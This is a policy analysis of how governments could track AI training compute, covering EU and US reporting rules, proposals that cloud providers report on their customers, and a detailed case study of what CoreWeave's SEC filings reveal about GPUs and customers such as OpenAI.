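For example, 3,200 H100s running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and 40% utilization, would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A company can also estimate compute from the model's design, and a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. If a developer trained entirely on rented machines, its cloud provider would know the number of chips, their peak speed and how long they ran. The act does not require the provider to report these figures, so the AI Office has to start from what the developer reports.

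The act's rules may also exclude models that a laboratory trains and uses only internally. A list of models would not show how much hardware a developer holds in total, because much of it serves users or runs experiments that never become a product.

Data centers in the EU report under a separate energy law, the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive. Operators of sites with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment must report yearly on each site's power capacity, electricity and water use, and other indicators. That threshold would cover almost any site that CoreWeave might rent in an EU country. Figures for individual sites are confidential, so the public sees only totals for each country and for the EU.

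The energy reports include a measure of server capacity, but it comes from tests designed for ordinary servers and doesn't measure GPU speed well. If officials knew that a site held only AI hardware, they could roughly estimate the number of GPUs from the site's power, but they still wouldn't know which laboratory was using them.

### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53, from September 2025, was the first US state safety law specifically for frontier developers. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law doesn't require a compute figure in any of these documents, but a developer that says it is covered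 confirms that it has trained a model above the threshold or has started to. New York's amended RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, could replace these state laws before they develop further. It would require companies to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft concerning a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block dangerous models. Neither account mentions a duty to report compute.

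Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the policy paper that preceded the draft, the rules would cover only companies that develop very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Officials could check revenue and research budgets against a company's accounts, but they would still depend on the developer for the compute figure.

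The bill closest to a public register of large AI sites is H.R. 9183, an environmental bill. It would require AI data centers above 50 MW, including groups of connected buildings, to report yearly to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A 2024 version of the bill would have set up only a voluntary reporting system.

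The 50 MW threshold is close to Biden's threshold for clusters. At 2.4 kW each, 50 MW could power about 21,000 Blackwell GPUs, which together would perform just over 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The reports would describe environmental effects, which may or may not include each site's power capacity, and would not have to name customers. The agency could fine an operator for failing to report only after the report was six months overdue.

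*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. H.R. 9183 and the FRONTIER Act will lapse if they have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### The case for reporting by cloud providers

Several researchers argue that governments should get this information from cloud providers as well as developers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that providers check the identity of customers who rent enough compute to build a frontier model, as banks must do with their clients. In their view this would allow more precise control than limits on chip sales, because a provider can restrict how much compute one customer gets and cut off access at any time.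 A government cannot easily do either once a company has bought the chips.

Providers may also be able to tell what customers are doing without reading their data. Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers already have most of the information needed to estimate how much compute a job has used and whether it is training or inference. A large training run typically keeps thousands of GPUs busy and exchanging data for weeks, while the load from serving users rises and falls during the day. This distinction has become less clear as developers use more reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers during training.

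*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader point that compute is easier to detect and measure than data or algorithms, and that only a few companies make the most advanced chips. It discusses an international registry of AI chips, among other measures, and warns that badly designed controls could invade privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power.

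In its comment on BIS's proposed quarterly reports, the Future of Life Institute also called for a chip registry (Chaudhry, 2024). A registry would catch hardware that a cluster threshold misses. For example, a company could have 75,000 Blackwell GPUs in five separate clusters of 15,000, none of which would reach the threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The institute also wanted a confidential channel for employees to report concerns, which could help officials learn of false or missing reports.

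### Objections on cost, secrecy and privacy

The burden on companies is a much stronger objection to the identity checks than to the quarterly reports. The checks would have applied to every foreign customer of a US cloud provider, however small. The internet infrastructure group i2Coalition (2024) warned of harm to a wide range of companies, and ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that the rules would make US providers less competitive. Commerce estimated that the quarterly reports would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 83 hours each per quarter, which is small for a company that can spend $140 million on one training run. The number of companies above the thresholds has probably grown since 2024, but Commerce could raise the thresholds to limit it.

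Trade secrets are a more serious problem. A competitor could learn a great deal about a company's strategy from a list of the training runs it plans for the next six months. Both the proposed US rule and the EU's AI Act would keep such details confidential, but then outside researchers could not check them. A possible compromise is the EU's approach to energy data, which combines confidential reports with public totals. Totals could still reveal one company's figures in a small country or a market with only two or three large operators.

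A government file describing the largest AI clusters and how their owners protect them would also attract spies. Commerce acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. Basic facts about hardware are the least risky part, because satellite images and landlords' announcements already reveal the location and approximate power of many large sites. Descriptions of security measures could help an attacker directly. A rule that asked only for the size, location and customer of each cluster would reduce the harm if the file were stolen.

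The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argued that the customer identification rule would make cloud companies hand over customer records for which the Stored Communications Act requires a subpoena, court order or warrant (CDT 2024). The group also feared that large collections of identity documents would make the providers targets. Congress could address the legal objection by passing a law that authorizes the reports. Personal data is a minor concern for training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because almost all the customers are large companies and counting compute does not require their credit card numbers or internet addresses.

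Determined customers might also hide who they are. When Commerce first consulted on identity checks in 2021, some respondents said that skilled attackers would get around them. Evading the checks is easy with a small account but much harder for someone renting tens of thousands of GPUs, who has to negotiate a contract and often pay in advance. Even then, a provider may know its customer without knowing the final user. Lau and colleagues mention Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer that faces allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

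Foreign developers could also move to providers outside the United States. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported the identity checks despite their limitations but advised Commerce to delay the training reports until allies had adopted matching rules. Moving is harder at the frontier than elsewhere, since five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It is still possible, because neoclouds such as Nebius, based in Amsterdam, now sign contracts worth billions of dollars. American developers would have less to gain from moving if the rule covered them wherever they rented, as the 2024 proposal for quarterly reports would have covered their training runs.

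## How far financial disclosure can stand in for compute reporting

A regulator could learn from CoreWeave's filings that the company owns a very large fleet of GPUs, roughly how much power the fleet has, and how much the biggest customers pay. The filings do not show which laboratory trains which model on the hardware, or whether a training run passes a legal threshold. For a listed neocloud, filings could therefore provide much of the information in a register of hardware owners, but they could not replace reports on training runs.

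### What a regulator would ask

| Question | Answer in the filings | Example from CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips? | Answered | $36.4 billion of property and equipment, mostly GPUs, on the balance sheet in March 2026 |
| How many, and of what type? | Partly | More than 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, with no split by model and no update in the next annual report |
| Where are they? | Partly | 43 data centers in six countries, without a list of sites |
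| Who pays for them? | Partly | Microsoft named for 2024, but only a "Customer B" in 2026 |
| Who uses them? | Unanswered | No sign of whether Microsoft passes its capacity on to OpenAI |
| Does a training run cross a threshold? | Unanswered | OpenAI contracts valued in dollars, not operations |
| How are they secured? | Partly | A yearly account of how the company manages cyber risk, but not of how it protects a given cluster |
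| How current is the answer? | Partly | Quarterly accounts within 45 days, but a GPU count almost two years old |

CoreWeave could complete several of the partial answers from its own records. It has to know which GPUs are at each site to run them and pledge them to lenders. Its auditor has probably seen such records too, because auditors normally test whether large assets exist, and property and equipment made up about two-thirds of the assets CoreWeave reported in March 2026.

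The two unanswered questions are harder because CoreWeave may not know the answers if a customer resells its capacity or splits a training run between cloud companies.

### One customer in one quarter

A regulator who wanted to know how much capacity OpenAI rented from CoreWeave between January and March 2026 would have found the relevant facts in material that CoreWeave published over 14 months.

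| Published | Document | Fact about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Press release, prospectus | Commitment of up to $11.9 billion, to October 2030 |
| May 2025 | 10-Q | Commitment of up to $4.0 billion, to April 2029 |
| July 2025 | Loan announcement | $2.6 billion loan to equip data centers for OpenAI |
| September 2025 | 8-K | Commitment of up to $6.5 billion |
| May 2026 | 10-Q for the quarter | $1.7 billion of the loan drawn by 31 March; Customer B, possibly OpenAI, at 20% of revenue |

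Before the quarter began, the regulator would have known the size of OpenAI's commitments but not how much of the capacity was running. The 10-Q was due by 15 May because CoreWeave was still a "non-accelerated filer", and such companies have 45 days after the quarter ends to file.

If Customer B was OpenAI, it paid $416 million for the quarter, or $1.66 billion at an annual rate. CoreWeave's published figures at the time implied yearly revenue of $8.8 million to $10.3 million per megawatt, so OpenAI would have rented about 160 to 190 MW. If Customer B was Meta, OpenAI paid less than $208 million and rented at most about 95 MW. A rough estimate from the loan is lower, since $1.7 billion would have equipped about 57 MW at the 2024 cost of $30 million per megawatt, though some of that equipment may not have been running yet.

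The regulator's estimate in May would therefore have been about 57 to 190 MW, excluding anything OpenAI used through Microsoft. Even 57 MW could power about 40,000 H100s, and 32,000 of them could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. But the filings would not show whether OpenAI used those GPUs for training or to answer ChatGPT users. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, OpenAI would have had until 15 January 2026, four months before the 10-Q was due, to list any 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run it planned.

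### The case for relying on filings

A government can use CoreWeave's filings without a new law or agency. The company kept publishing them through 2025 and 2026, after President Trump had revoked the order behind the federal reporting plan. But the filings depend on the company staying independent and listed. If a hyperscaler bought it, CoreWeave would no longer publish separate notes on its customers.

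Anyone can read financial filings, which is their clearest advantage over confidential reports to a government. Researchers can compare CoreWeave's figures with those of its landlords, lenders and customers, and find errors that an official with one confidential form might miss.

Tech Policy Press argues in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that public oversight of AI should begin with the existing 10-K, 10-Q and 8-K filings, because auditors, banks, journalists and lawyers can all act on what companies disclose there.

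Shareholders can sue over false statements without waiting for a regulator, and the proposed class action over CoreWeave's data center delays concerns physical capacity as well as revenue. But investors have to show that a misstatement cost them money, so a wrong GPU count that left revenue unchanged might never reach a court. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, so a direct reporting rule would also carry penalties. Liability is therefore mainly an advantage of financial disclosure over voluntary statements.

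The audit is better evidence of payments than of hardware, and revenue is easier to compare between companies than megawatts.

### Where filings fall short

Materiality is a smaller obstacle to disclosing CoreWeave's hardware than to disclosing its customers' activities, because a company that rents out GPUs can hardly describe its business without discussing them. For AI laboratories that go public, WJLTA's *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?* argues that the materiality test is broad enough to cover their critical dependence on cloud and chip suppliers. It is much harder to argue that investors need to know how many operations a particular training run used.

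The biggest gap in financial disclosure is at the hyperscalers. Microsoft's revenue was about $282 billion in the financial year ending June 2025, so a customer would have to pay it about $28 billion a year to reach the 10% disclosure threshold. OpenAI apparently paid Microsoft a little less than $17 billion in 2025. Microsoft's filings can therefore omit a contract that would dominate CoreWeave's. Microsoft and four other companies own most of the world's AI compute, so this gap affects most of the hardware a regulator would want to track.

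For private companies such as OpenAI, suppliers' filings give only a wide range, as in the example above.

An 8-K on a new contract can give a regulator years of warning before the GPUs arrive, while quarterly accounts appear weeks after the quarter ends. The regulator therefore has the least information about what is running now, which it would need to know in an emergency such as a stolen model or an AI system acting outside its developer's control.

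Redaction would matter less if the SEC agreed to share the full contracts it obtains with the Commerce Department, though companies would probably object.

Despite these weaknesses, officials can use filings to check direct reports. If a cloud company told Commerce that it had 50 MW of clusters but its filings showed that it earned $1.5 billion a year from them, officials would have good reason to question the report, since CoreWeave would need about 160 MW to earn that much.

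### The conflict minerals rule

Congress has used securities law for wider public purposes before. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to make companies investigate whether tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors. Congress wanted to reduce the money that armed groups earned from mining.

Under the rule, a company first decides whether any of these minerals are necessary to its products. If so, it must make a good faith effort to find their country of origin and describe the results on a public form. If the minerals may have come from the region, it must trace the supply chain and publish a fuller report.

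Manufacturers challenged the rule. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld most of it, but held that forcing companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated free speech. The court reaffirmed this in 2015. SEC staff responded in April 2017 that they would not recommend enforcing the third step. According to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), that relief was still in effect, while the first two steps remained binding.

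Even the remaining duties may not last. In June 2026 two leaders of the House Financial Services Committee asked Trump to let the SEC lift or rewrite them, arguing that the rule weakens American access to minerals and helps China (Ripon Advance, *Hill, Huizenga call on Trump to help reinforce U.S. access*, 2026). The law lets the president waive the requirements on national security grounds.

A compute rule with similar backing from Congress would have a good chance in court if it asked for plain facts, such as megawatts or the number of GPUs. A requirement to label a data center or customer as dangerous would be easier to challenge. The history also shows that a rule can survive in court and still lose much of its force, since a staff statement alone stopped enforcement of the most demanding step.

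### The climate disclosure rule

The SEC adopted its climate rule in March 2024, by three votes to two, without a specific instruction from Congress. The rule would have required companies to describe material climate risks and report certain costs of severe weather in their accounts. Larger companies would also have had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, if material, and have an outside party check them. Emissions are a physical quantity, like megawatts or a number of GPUs.

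The rule never took effect. States, companies and industry groups sued, and the SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 while the case continued. Under new leadership, the SEC stopped defending the rule in March 2025. The federal appeals court paused the case that September without deciding whether the rule was lawful, and in May 2026 the SEC proposed to withdraw it. The public comment period ended on 3 August, but the SEC does not appear to have made a final decision by late 2026.

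In *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), the SEC argues that any new disclosure must resemble the items Congress listed in the securities laws, which concern a company's business and finances. The SEC adds that investor interest and easier comparison between companies are not enough to justify a rule. It also objects that companies would have had to measure their emissions just to find out whether those emissions were material.

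In *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule*, Dewey (2026) argues that this reading is too narrow. The Securities Act lets the SEC require "such other information" as it considers necessary or appropriate to protect investors. The SEC has used its powers to add many subjects that Congress did not list, including environmental risks in the 1970s. Dewey warns that any disclosure without a close link to financial information would be at risk if courts accept the new reading.

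A GPU reporting rule would be easier to defend than the climate rule, even on the SEC's narrow reading. GPUs are a neocloud's main assets, and the company already counts them. The SEC acknowledges that it has required disclosures tailored to the risks of particular industries. Oil and gas companies, for example, must report their reserves in physical units. A compute rule could likewise cover only companies that own or rent out a lot of AI hardware, whereas the climate rule covered almost every listed company.

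Requiring companies to disclose how compute is used would be harder to justify. The SEC criticized the climate rule for demanding information about suppliers and customers that was only remotely connected to the company's own results. It could make the same objection to a rule that required CoreWeave to publish what OpenAI does with its GPUs.

The courts may be skeptical too. In late 2024 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC-approved Nasdaq rule on board diversity. Mondaq's *Preparing For The 2026 Public Company Reporting Season* quotes the court as saying that "disclosure is not an end in itself" and must relate to fraud, speculation or another harm the law addresses. The SEC could argue that GPU counts help investors spot a company that overstates its capacity, but it could not easily argue this for a count of computing operations that it wanted for AI safety.

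The SEC also expects companies to volunteer much of what investors want, but CoreWeave's missing GPU count shows that they can stop.

### Proposals for AI disclosure through the SEC

Most proposals in this area concern AI risks, not hardware. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC explain which AI activities and risks are material and add them to existing filings. The proposal is modeled on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires companies to report a material incident on an 8-K within four business days. The paper's examples of AI incidents include major outages and the loss of access to an essential outside model.

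The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee made a more modest proposal in late 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025) reports that the committee's draft asked the SEC to have companies define AI, describe how they use it and explain how their boards oversee it. These disclosures would reveal little about who holds GPUs. The committee's advice is not binding, and Intelligize's *SEC Committee Push for AI Disclosures Sparks Regulatory Deja Vu* reports that SEC Chairman Paul Atkins and Commissioner Hester Peirce were skeptical.

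Some members of Congress would assign disclosure to bodies other than the SEC. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* describes a House bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for the largest AI models. The FTC would not have to show a benefit to investors, as the SEC must, and its rules could cover private developers. A Senate bill on financial firms' exposure to AI, described in Traders Union's *U.S. senators propose AI exposure disclosure bill for financial firms*, would lead to a public report by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US financial regulators. The report could show how much lenders have at stake in AI but would not have to include a count of the hardware behind their loans.

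### Changes that would make filings more useful

A standard table would fill the largest gap in the physical data. It could list accelerators (GPUs and other AI chips) in service by model and country, along with active and contracted power. For CoreWeave, it would replace the estimate of 0.7 to 1.0 million GPUs for September 2026 with a reported count.

The SEC would first have to decide whether power includes cooling, when a chip counts as "in service" and which company reports a chip that one firm owns and another operates. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for deciding which activities count toward an AI model's compute or how to report them. A table of hardware could avoid most of that problem, because counting installed chips is simpler than counting the operations in a training run.

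Requiring companies to name every customer that accounts for at least 10% of revenue would identify Customer B and partly restore an old rule in Regulation S-K. Until 2020, companies had to name such a customer if losing it would seriously harm the business. The SEC then replaced that rule with a more general requirement to disclose dependence on certain customers. Naming customers would be a small burden, but it would reveal some of the customers' supply arrangements to competitors.

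The SEC could add a fixed dollar threshold to the 10%-of-revenue test so that large buyers do not drop out of a supplier's disclosures as it grows. With a threshold of $250 million a quarter, Customer C would have stayed on CoreWeave's list in the third quarter of 2026 if it had spent as much as in the second. A fixed threshold would matter even more at Microsoft, where it would capture contracts worth far less than 10% of revenue.

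Large compute contracts could also have their own item on Form 8-K. Companies would then have to report these contracts within four business days, even if they regarded them as ordinary business. CoreWeave apparently regarded Meta's $21 billion order that way. A similar item for long delivery delays would give earlier notice of problems like those in 2025.

Covering private companies would require a different change, and Moini argues in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* that disclosure duties should start once a company reaches a certain size. Current law already requires some unlisted companies to register with the SEC, mainly those with more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 shareholders of record, but a company can stay below the shareholder limit however valuable it becomes. A test based on revenue or compute spending would cover OpenAI before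 its share offering, but only Congress could create one that overrides the existing limits.

The SEC is unlikely to make these changes soon. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what appears to be a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K to remove detailed requirements and leave materiality as the only standard. The firm also doubts that all the reforms will outlast the current administration, so a later SEC could take a different view.

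### Less frequent reports and fewer checks

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-year report, Form 10-S, instead of three 10-Qs a year. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) explains that a company would choose once a year by ticking a box on its 10-K. The new form would contain the same kinds of information as a 10-Q and have the same deadline of 40 or 45 days.

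Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, and two other investor groups objected to the SEC's proposal to scale back quarterly reporting, warning of wider information gaps and higher costs. The campaign group Keep It Quarterly claims in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) that the SEC received more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed. The change was still a proposal on 23 November 2026, according to A&O Shearman, which expected the SEC to finish some of its rules on public companies in early 2027.

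If CoreWeave had reported twice a year in 2026, readers would not have seen any customer's share of revenue for a period including the first quarter until mid-August. They would then have seen only half-year figures, about 40% for Customer A and 23% for Customer B. Customer C would probably have been missing, since its share was below 10% in the first quarter and barely reached 10% in the second.

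Losing the third-quarter report would have mattered more, because Customer B overtook Customer A in that quarter. CoreWeave disclosed the change in its 10-Q in November. With half-year reports, it would not have appeared until the 10-K in early 2027, and even then the annual figures might not show it directly. If both customers keep their third-quarter shares in the fourth, Customer A will still lead for the full year, by about 30% to 28%. A reader would have to subtract the first-half figures from the annual ones to see that Customer B had moved ahead.

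Some quarterly figures would remain available under semiannual reporting. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* notes that companies could still publish results for the other quarters in 8-K releases. CoreWeave already reports its backlog and megawatts in such releases, but its customers' shares of revenue appear in the notes to the accounts, which it could leave out of the releases.

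CoreWeave would probably keep filing every quarter even if the SEC made semiannual reporting optional. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* predicts that most large and medium-sized companies will do so, because investors expect quarterly figures and loan agreements typically require them. CoreWeave has more reason than most to keep investors informed because it borrows so often. A company with enough cash and private lenders could more easily give quarterly figures only to its lenders.

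Another proposal would weaken the checks on CoreWeave's figures even if the company kept reporting quarterly. Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda* reports that a company would need an auditor's opinion on its financial controls only once it had reported for 60 months and had publicly held shares worth at least $2 billion. CoreWeave would apparently be exempt until 2030, and SpaceX and Anthropic until 2031, despite their size. Auditors would still examine their annual accounts, but investors might have to rely on CoreWeave's own statement that it had fixed the weaknesses in its controls.
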